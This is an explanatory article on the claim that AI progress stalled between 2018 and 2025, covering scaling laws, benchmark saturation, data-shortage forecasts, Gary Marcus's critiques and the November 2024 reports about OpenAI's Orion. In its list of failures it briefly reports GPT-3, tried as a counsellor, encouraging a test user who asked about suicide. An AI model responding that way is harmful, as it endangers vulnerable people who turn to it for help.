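# The claim that AI progress has stalled, and how the evidence overturned it

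## What the claim says, and how AI progress is measured

Between 2018 and 2025 many researchers, journalists, investors and officials said that artificial intelligence (AI) had stopped improving, or was about to. The claim won its widest acceptance in November 2024, when news outlets reported that the largest training runs were disappointing the companies that paid for them, and again in August 2025, after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-5. The measurements of the following year contradicted it. They did not contradict everything that people had meant by it, because the same few phrases (AI has "stalled", "plateaued", "hit a wall") stood for at least five different claims:

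1. Larger pre-training runs give smaller gains, pre-training being the first and largest stage in the making of a model.
2. The best AI systems are no more capable than the best systems of some earlier date.
3. Users notice no improvement from one model to the next.
4. The economic effects are missing: firms buy AI, and productivity, profits and employment look much as before.
5. Current methods will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.

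Only the claim about the best systems describes a stall in the ordinary sense, a period in which the most capable models in existence (frontier models) stop getting more capable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents an OECD scenario, one of four for 2030, in which AI capabilities stay largely where they were in 2025. The historical parallel is the passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The OECD considered this outcome plausible. However, people have often offered evidence for one of the other four claims as if it were evidence for this one.

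### How a model gets its abilities

Developers build a modern language model in stages, and each stage consumes computing power, or "compute".

In pre-training, developers run an enormous quantity of text through a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

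Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

Inference is the use of the finished model. Every answer uses some compute, but the amount can vary widely. A reasoning model, the type OpenAI introduced in September 2024, uses more because it works through a long chain of steps before it answers. A developer who wants a better system can therefore put more resources into pre-training, post-training or inference, and if one brings disappointing gains, the other two are still available.

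### The scaling law, and why its returns diminish

Most of the argument about "scaling" concerns pre-training, and centers on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average it over a large body of text. A loss of 3 (in units called nats) corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

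Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell in a strikingly regular way as they increased model size, data or compute. For compute, when they spent it in the best way and had enough data, the fit was

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

where C is the compute for training and C_c is a constant. In words, loss is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.05. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

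The exponent is very small. Ten to the power of −0.05 is 0.89, so each tenfold rise in compute cuts loss by about 11%. If a model starts with a loss of 3.00, ten times the compute brings it to 2.67, a hundred times to 2.38, and a thousand times to 2.12. The gains are 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26, and each requires ten times as much additional compute as the one before. Halving the loss to 1.50 would take 2^20 times the original compute, or about a million times as much.

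The formula predicts diminishing returns, so nothing has gone wrong when a company gets a smaller gain from a much larger run, as in this example. Kaplan and colleagues described these diminishing returns in 2020, before anyone had built the models that made scaling famous. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise states that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. A loss well above the formula's prediction would be surprising.

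Progress looked steady for so long because compute grew by equal multiples rather than equal amounts. Bengio and colleagues put the growth for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Under the 2020 exponent, a fivefold rise cuts loss by roughly 8%, so loss falls by that percentage every year while the growth continues. The same curve shows diminishing returns when plotted against spending and a steady fall when plotted against time. But investors may at some point decline to pay for another multiple. Bengio and colleagues estimate computing costs of about $500 million for a frontier run and $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Better algorithms partly offset the need for more spending. On the estimate they cite, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year.

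A pure power law also cannot be right for ever, since it heads towards a loss of zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. More than one word can sensibly follow "she opened the". Kaplan and colleagues noted that their trend had to level off for this reason. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the formula after training more than 400 models:

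L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants are A = 406.4, B = 410.7 and E = 1.69. The N term is the penalty for a finite model, and the D term is the penalty for finite training. E is the irreducible term. It should correspond to the entropy of natural text, which is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor.

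Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula is usually named after it. For a model of that size trained on that much data, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is a floor that no model can go below. Ten times the compute, split equally between size and data as they recommend, would bring the loss to about 1.86. That is only a 4% reduction in the total loss, but it is a cut of nearly 30% in the part above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might bring a significant gain in quality. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published fit describes the reconstructed data poorly, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the shape of the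 formula matters more here.

### Why lower loss is not the same as more capability

People want a language model to write working code or answer a medical question correctly, and its loss predicts success at such tasks less reliably than the smooth curves suggest.

Chinchilla itself is an example. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and on a sample of web pages its prediction error was about 3.5% lower. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, which Hoffmann and colleagues give as an improvement of more than 7%. A modest difference in prediction went with a larger difference in test results. (It also came from a better recipe, with no extra compute at all.)

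Performance on other tasks is less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. Computing the loss on a different text could reverse the ranking of two training datasets. The models were mostly small, and Lourie and colleagues say better techniques may remove some of the irregularity. However, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

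*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which loss did correspond to capability across changes in scale and architecture, as long as the pre-training data stayed fixed. Bengio and colleagues report that training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, so successive frontier models will rarely meet that condition.

There is also a simple reason why small gains can matter more than they appear to. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the whole. The chance of finishing t steps is p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round and ask how long a task the model can finish with a success rate of s. The answer is

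H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With the required success rate s at 50%, a model that is right 99% of the time per step can complete a task of about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can complete about 693. The second model can handle tasks ten times as long, even though it would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, where most people would call the two models equal.

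The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption fails. They gave models a small dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. Even the best of these fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, partly because models made more errors when the preceding text contained their own earlier errors. Larger models still lasted much longer. Performance on this toy task is little evidence of the economic value of long tasks, but it does show that a short test can miss a difference between models that a long one reveals.

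Finally, the loss in these formulas is that of the pre-trained model, and the formulas do not include post-training or inference compute. A system could improve a great deal through either without changing the loss that the scaling laws describe.

### Benchmarks, time horizons and the ECI

Researchers therefore measure capability directly, mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, such as several hundred science questions or a collection of software bugs to repair. This lets researchers compare models until the best ones all score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated, and a chart of its scores levels off whether or not the models are still improving.

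*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The paper's index measures how tightly the leading models cluster and takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so this count does not mean that models have mastered 29 kinds of task. The paper distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models cluster well below the ceiling. Stagnation may reflect a real limit of current models, but it may equally come from noise or defects in the test. One of the paper's examples is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions. A flat line on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence of a stall until someone has ruled out saturation and defects in the test.

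Rising scores can overstate progress. The test questions may have been in the models' training data, and Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evaluation gap" between performance on tests and usefulness in practice.

The time horizon is an attempt at a scale with a higher ceiling. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, first works out how long tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for an hour. Nor can the model be trusted with every one-hour job, because it fails half the time at that length and the tasks are mainly well-specified software work, without the incomplete information and difficult colleagues of a real office.

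Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. This score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), can still measure progress after any one benchmark saturates, but it doesn't show which abilities improved.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, points out that a score depends on the version of the test, the prompt, the compute allowed for each answer and the judge, as well as on the model. In his audit of the public record, 73% of the substantive quantitative observations came from METR's time-horizon programme. He selected the 62 systems in the audit himself, so that share may not hold for the whole record, but it is still a good reason to want measures from different makers to agree before believing any of them.

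### What would refute each claim

The claim about pre-training has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that each further multiple of compute reduces loss by less than the one before. The scaling law predicts this, so only equal or growing reductions from equal multiples of compute would refute it. The strong reading is that the law no longer holds, and a large new run whose loss landed on the predicted line would be enough to refute that. Outsiders can seldom check, because training-compute estimates are often missing. Costa found none for 19 of the 27 closed models in his sample, including every closed release from 2026.

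Refuting the claim about the best systems requires a new system that succeeds where no earlier system could, on tests where scores can still rise, and preferably on several tests from different sources. Such a system can appear even when gains from pre-training are disappointing. GPT-5 outperformed OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, and Bengio and colleagues think it likely that OpenAI trained it with less compute. The Centre for Future Generations essay *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* compares the situation to the car industry when gains from improving the combustion engine had slowed but the first hybrid and electric cars were reaching the market, so the slowdown in engines did not mean that cars had stopped improving.

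Blind comparisons, in which people choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them, test whether users notice improvement. A consistent preference for the newer model would refute the claim that they see no difference. But the claim can be true of many users while the best systems improve quickly. If a model already drafted your emails well, a successor that can also prove theorems will draft them about equally well. Similarly, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. Users' impressions are also unreliable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks.

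The relevant evidence for the economic claim is output, productivity, profits and jobs. In its absolute form, the claim was already false by early 2026, because some studies had found that programmers finished certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI, though Bengio and colleagues saw no effect yet on overall employment. Weak aggregate effects are a poor guide to capability because adoption takes time. Diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Economic effects could also keep growing for years after capability stalled, as firms learned to use the AI they had.

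The claim that current methods will not lead to AGI is the hardest to refute. Only a system built with those methods that met a definition of AGI fixed in advance would refute it. Rapid progress is compatible with the claim, because a method can improve systems greatly and still fall short of AGI. A stall would not prove the claim either, because progress could stop for lack of electricity or investment even if the methods were adequate. Doubting that language models will lead to AGI therefore does not commit someone to a view on whether next year's model will be better than this year's.

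## 2018 to early 2023: the first predictions that deep learning would reach its limits

By 2018 AI research had been through two collapses in funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI was too brittle, narrow and superficial for practical use, and the field entered its first "AI winter", a period of declining funding and interest. Another came in the late 1980s, when companies lost faith in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Both winters followed years of confident promises. Such promises became common again after 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and companies began to spend billions on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Anyone who knew this history could reasonably expect a third winter. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compared the newest critique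 of deep learning with Hubert Dreyfus's critique of an earlier generation of AI and found a strong resemblance.

### Marcus's critical appraisal of 2018

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published the newest critique, *Deep Learning*, in 2018. He listed ten weaknesses of deep learning and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall".

Most of Marcus's ten criticisms of deep learning stem from one problem. A neural network does well on cases that lie between the examples in its training data (interpolation) and badly on cases outside them (extrapolation). Marcus's simplest demonstration dated from 1997. He trained small networks to return whatever number they were given, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks learned to do this, even for some even numbers that were not in the training set, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary),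 a network returned 14 (1110). Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the training examples never required a 1 in the last place. The networks had learned a narrower rule that gave the right answer on all of those examples.

Marcus argued that the much larger networks of 2017 failed in the same way. One that played the video game Breakout well did badly when researchers moved the paddle to a slightly different height. In a reading test, Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted irrelevant sentences into the passages, and the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on questions of everyday reasoning, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and as far as he knew, nobody had even tried it on them. He wanted to supplement deep learning with other techniques, not abandon it. He also feared that disappointment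 with chatbots and driverless cars could bring on another AI winter.

Marcus's diagnosis has held up better than his forecast. Deep learning still needs a great deal of data. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, far more than a person could read in a lifetime. But next-word prediction needs no human labels, so developers could use the enormous amount of existing text. Marcus had considered training without labels and correctly expected that systems would still need as much data as before. He underestimated, though, how much a network could do once its training data covered so much that few ordinary requests fell far outside it.

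### The argument from cost

Jérôme Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, told a conference in July 2019 that the rising cost of compute was keeping him up at night. According to VentureBeat (2019), he cited an OpenAI analysis in which the compute behind the leading systems had grown tenfold a year since 2012. He said companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford for a single experiment. More compute would still bring gains, he said, but progress would "go slower" because nobody could keep increasing compute at that rate.

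Pesenti was right that the pace could not last. At constant prices, tenfold growth each year would have turned a $1 million experiment in 2019 into a $10 trillion one by 2026. Growth did slow, to about fivefold a year according to a report by Bengio and colleagues. But Pesenti was wrong about what companies could afford, since the same report puts the cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million. Econlib suggests that people underestimated AI progress partly because they misjudged how much money would go into it, just as people had doubted the Manhattan Project because it seemed too expensive. In a later interview with Weights & Biases, Pesenti was excited by the progress of large language models, though sceptical of the term "AGI".

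Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, tried to measure the problem. They went through 1,058 papers in five areas, including image recognition, question answering and translation, and compared the error rates of the systems with the compute behind them. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they plotted error against compute on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line with a slope of −0.11. If performance is the inverse of the error rate, this means that

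compute ∝ performance^9

Halving the error therefore takes 2^9, or about 500, times the compute.

Part of this computing requirement follows from theory. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. If the network has to grow in step with the data, it also becomes four times as large, and the computation for training, which is proportional to their product, rises sixteenfold. Computation therefore grows with the fourth power of the reduction in error. Thompson and colleagues took the gap between the fourth power and the ninth as a sign that much more efficient methods might exist.

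The best ImageNet system they considered had an error of 11.5% and cost about $1 million to train. They extrapolated that an error of 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion. Their popular version of the argument, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* in IEEE Spectrum, projected from recent trends that error would fall to 5% by 2025, and that reaching this level would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month, according to the passage quoted by Mind Matters (2021).

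Nobody spent the $100 billion. Google's CoCa model got the error down to about 9% in 2022, still well above the target, and even the $500 million estimate for a frontier training run is only 0.5% of that sum. This doesn't refute the paper, which did not assume that anyone would spend the money. It used the figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and warned that performance would otherwise stagnate.

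The $100 billion estimate was also very uncertain. Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, and 2.3^9 is only about 1,800, which would make the cost roughly $2 billion. The higher figure matches an exponent of about 14, which Thompson and colleagues got from a less precise measure of compute, based on the number of processors, their speed and their running time. They also fitted an exponential curve, which described the data about as well but put the cost of the same improvement at $10^19, or about 100,000 years of the world's current economic output. These estimates are too far apart to predict when progress will become unaffordable.

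Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law for language models in the same year. Ten times the compute cuts the error by 22% on the ImageNet line, but cuts a language model's loss by only 11% on Kaplan's. Error and loss are different quantities, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the language curve doesn't look more favorable. OpenAI still went on arguing for larger models. Whether a curve like this leads to a halt depends on how much the next improvement is worth to whoever pays for it, which neither exponent measures.

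The history of neural networks partly supported Thompson and colleagues, since a shortage of compute had held the field back for a long time, though not permanently. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little the simplest neural networks could do. Researchers already knew that extra layers might help, but the computers of the time were too slow, and much of the work stopped. Over the following decades, hardware improved by a factor of about 50,000, which made networks with more layers practical.

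### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus returned to the subject in March 2022 with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the science magazine Nautilus. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any text fluently, and Marcus was arguing against some researchers' belief that larger versions of such models would lead to AGI. Two months after the essay, Nando de Freitas, then at the AI company DeepMind, expressed that belief when he wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus later quoted the line in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025).

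Marcus rejected this view, arguing that the scaling curves measured the wrong thing, since predicting words is not the same as understanding them. The curves were also only observations, and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He cited the developers' own research as evidence that this was already happening. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had found that scaling faltered on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and Google researchers had concluded that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. "We may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", he wrote. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols, as ordinary software does.

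The essay contained a long list of failures:

- Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation the person drinks it and dies.
- When another team tried GPT-3 as a counsellor, it encouraged a test user who asked about suicide.
- Replika, a chatbot built on GPT-3, claimed that Bill Gates had invented COVID-19.
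- Image systems labelled an apple as an iPod because of a piece of paper with that word on it, and an overturned bus as a snowplough.
- A Tesla in "Full Self-Driving" mode failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the road.
- Deep learning still struggled with arithmetic.
- In a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.
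- Not one radiologist had lost a job to AI, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2016 that it would read scans better than people within five years.

The best-known replies were jokes that didn't address the argument about what the scaling curves measure. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that AI was not hitting a wall and that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, waited about a month, until the company had released its image generator DALL-E, then asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic".

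### The list after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a year after the essay, and some of the failures on the list soon looked dated. The grape juice is the clearest case. Current assistants treat the drink as harmless, and anyone can repeat the test. The original mistake may also have had little to do with scale, because early GPT-3 was close to a base model and a story in which the drinker dies is plausible. Post-training has since made a reply like the one about suicide much less likely, though a safe answer to one blunt question doesn't guarantee a safe answer after hours of conversation.

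Models became much better at arithmetic. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 92% of a standard set of school-level math word problems, up from 57% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. But in February 2025 the researcher Andrej Karpathy found that Grok 3, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, still made occasional mistakes in basic math and spelling.

The essay also holds up well on false statements, which persisted. Marcus reported that Grok 3, which had fifteen times the compute of Grok 2, described with certainty an earthquake in Billings, Montana, that had never happened. It also failed to label the main parts of a bicycle, so misreading images was another problem that persisted. In the same weeks, the mathematician Daniel Litt found many fabrications in the output of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. These anecdotes show that the errors had not gone away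 in three years of rapid scaling, but they don't include an error rate, so we can't use them to judge whether the errors had become rarer.

GPT-4 had little bearing on the Tesla or the NetHack contest, which involved other kinds of systems. The remark about radiologists concerned jobs, and employment is a poor test of what the software can do because approval and integration take so long. Marcus could be right that no radiologists had been replaced while Hinton was right, though early, about software reading scans.

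Critics have also faulted the essay for claims that Marcus never made. He did not write that language models would stop improving or fail as products, and he gave no date by which progress would end. He hedged the text with "may" and "perhaps" but did not hedge the title, which was all that most people read, by his own account in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*.

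### What Marcus says the essay meant

In that retrospective, from March 2024, Marcus granted "obvious and immense progress" since the essay, naming GPT-4 as an example. But he wrote that this was beside the point, because the essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough to overcome them. Later that year, in *CONFIRMED*, he wrote that the essay's central argument was that pure scaling would not solve hallucinations or abstraction. After Meta's Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025, a commentator concluded that "model and data size scaling are over". Marcus took this as confirmation of the core of what he had foreseen in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*. By May 2026 he was emphasising AGI again. In a post on X, Marcus (2026) wrote that the essay had not been about revenue or AI's upper limits, and that its substance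 was "100% correct".

These are different claims. The Llama 4 version is about returns to larger pre-training runs, while the accounts of 2024 and 2026 are mostly about whether current methods can reach AGI. The essay makes both claims. Its case for hybrids and its complaint that scaling had not produced "genuine comprehension" support his later reading. But he also wrote that the limits might already have arrived, which GPT-4 makes hard to defend. Within a year, OpenAI had a model that was plainly better at reasoning and common sense, two of the areas where he had reported that scaling was faltering. This does not fully refute him, because OpenAI did not disclose how much of the improvement came from scale.

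In the 2026 post Marcus also claimed that his remedy had succeeded. He counts Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, as a hybrid because it runs code and depends on conventional software around the language model. This is consistent with his 2022 essay, which counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves. However, this definition is so broad that it includes any language model with a calculator, and it is difficult to imagine a successful product that would count against him. The language model inside Claude Code also learned to write programs through deep learning.

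Early in 2025, Marcus conceded that he had not anticipated in the essay how well a system like Deep Research might work, though he thought the essay had been right in most other respects.

By then, people were using Marcus's title without reference to his argument. In November 2024, the newsletter Obsolete ran an article headlined *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* Its author later added a correction saying the expression had become so common that he hadn't realised Marcus coined it.

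## March 2023 to November 2024: the reports that scaling had stopped working

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, longer than any later model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024 by less than one point, a small difference on a scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. People who said in early 2024 that progress had become very slow were right.

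These are the successive highest scores in the index, as Epoch AI gives them:

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain on the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 4.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 | 4.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 5.9 |

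The early scores are imprecise. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 125.2 to 134.0, so Gemini's lead is doubtful. If Gemini is excluded, the best model in the summer of 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best score rose by only 4.2 points in 15 months, then by 12.3 in the six months to December. If Gemini is included, the best score rose by 6.5 points in 14 months, then by 10.0 in the next seven. Either way, the slow period was over by September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, two months before the well-known reports of a stall.

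The slow stretch was also a poor test of scaling, because hardly anyone had released a model with much more pre-training than GPT-4. Meta's largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, roughly twice Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%. Llama 3.1 405B scored 127.7 on the ECI, about two points above GPT-4. That small gain is not evidence that a model with ten times the compute would be disappointing.

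### The data-shortage argument

Many people expected larger runs to fail because developers would run out of text. Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended that data grow in proportion to model size, so a run with a hundred times the compute would need about ten times as many tokens. Companies can order more chips to get that compute, but doing so doesn't increase the amount of text people write.

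Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would probably exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. They revised the estimate in 2024, in *Will we run out of data?*, and put the usable stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started with the size of the indexed web, subtracted an allowance for poor and duplicated pages, and then raised the total because a model can train on the same text more than once. (Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same data worked almost as well as fresh data.) If training datasets kept growing at their past rate, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

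A rough calculation gives a similar date. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. At the growth rate of 2.5-fold a year that Bengio and colleagues report, datasets would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens in 2027. If the true stock were 1,000 trillion, they would reach it only about 16 months later. Even a large error in the estimate therefore changes the date fairly little, provided that the growth continues.

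However, this argument gave no reason to expect trouble in 2024. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run would need about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, more than a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4. Developers can use up the text sooner by training small models on far more tokens per parameter, which makes the finished models cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The best text, such as books and good code, is also scarcer than text in general, so it could run out first.

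The estimate covers only public text written by people, so it leaves out private messages, images, video and anything a model writes. Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient use of text might all allow progress to continue after the stock ran out. Many who cited the paper took it as a forecast for AI as a whole, though it predicted only that one input to pre-training would run out.

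### The reports of November 2024

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was among the first to describe a slowdown. In a podcast released early that month, he and his business partner Ben Horowitz said that adding chips at the same rate was no longer bringing the same improvement. Andreessen said that the leading models, several of which had by then caught up with GPT-4, seemed to be hitting the same ceiling on capabilities, though he added that many clever people were working on getting past it. Most of those models had been trained with compute of the same order as GPT-4's, so they would have performed similarly whether or not a ceiling existed.

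On 9 November The Information, a technology news site, published *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, about OpenAI's next large model, Orion. Altman had told staff in the spring that Orion already matched GPT-4 with only about a fifth of its training done. Employees who had since used it told The Information that it was better than OpenAI's earlier models, but that it improved on them far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was stronger at language tasks, but some researchers thought it might be no better at coding. According to the report, one cause was a shortage of good training text, and OpenAI was responding by training partly on synthetic data and putting more work into the stages after pre-training.

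The Information therefore claimed that one line of models, GPT, was improving more slowly and that OpenAI was changing its methods. TechCrunch's summary the same day dropped the restriction to GPT models in its headline, "OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown". Marcus responded with *CONFIRMED*, whose full title said that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns, which the scaling law had predicted since 2020.

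Reuters followed on 11 November with an interview with Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the strongest believers in scaling before he left to co-found Safe Superintelligence. Reuters paraphrased him as saying that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. In the direct quotes, he called the 2010s the age of scaling, said that everyone was now looking for the next thing, and added, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." Much of the article was about what that next thing might be, especially using more compute while a model answers. Reuters said in its headline that "current methods" were hitting limitations, although OpenAI was already selling one of the new methods.

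This was the strongest testimony of the month, because Sutskever knew the field from the inside and was contradicting a position he had helped to popularize. He also had a commercial interest in the claim, since his new company was looking for an alternative to scaling up pre-training, which he declined to describe to Reuters. In a lecture that December he made the data argument himself, comparing training data to a fossil fuel and saying that pre-training as the field knew it would end.

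The broadest report came from Bloomberg on 13 November. According to its sources, Orion had missed OpenAI's targets after its first round of training, and it did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data. OpenAI did not consider it as big an advance as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, which beat its predecessor on tests but by less than its size and cost seemed to justify. Bloomberg's headline was "OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI". The article supports the word "struggling", but all three companies had better models and were disappointed only by the size of the improvement.

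In December 2024, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, offered a different explanation for the reports about Anthropic. It wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and that Anthropic had kept it back to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied in January 2025 that a larger model had played any part in training Sonnet. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the Opus training run failed, succeeded but cost too much, or fell somewhere in between.

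### Hoel's argument and the replies

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, made the fullest case for a plateau that month, in *AI progress has plateaued at GPT-4 level*. He argued that more than a year and a half after GPT-4, no company had a model that deserved to be called its successor. Companies were now promoting systems that spend more compute on each answer, and he saw this as a sign that improvement in the underlying models had stalled. In his view, such systems search through possible answers, which is not the same as intelligence. A weak chess player with a week for each move may beat a stronger one with a minute without having become a better player.

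Hoel's distinction is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a neural network has learned. But it doesn't support the conclusion that AI progress has plateaued, since the best systems can improve through any stage of the process. The description is also incomplete, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in this way, rather than just giving an old model more time.

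The industry replied mostly with assertions, and none of the executives quoted here published a loss curve. Altman wrote on X that "there is no wall". Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that scaling would probably continue, but that he could be wrong. On 20 November Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, told investors that pre-training scaling was intact, though he described it as an empirical law and not a law of physics. All three stood to lose a great deal if investors believed that scaling had stopped working.

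In December, Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. They also noted how quickly the industry had moved from promising larger models to promising models that think for longer. They concluded that insiders' forecasts deserved less deference than they were getting, which applied to Sutskever's pessimism as much as to Altman's confidence.

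### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

Altman announced in February 2025 that OpenAI's next release would be GPT-4.5, which the company had called Orion internally. It came out on 27 February, and he warned that it was "a giant, expensive model" that would not crush benchmarks. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o.

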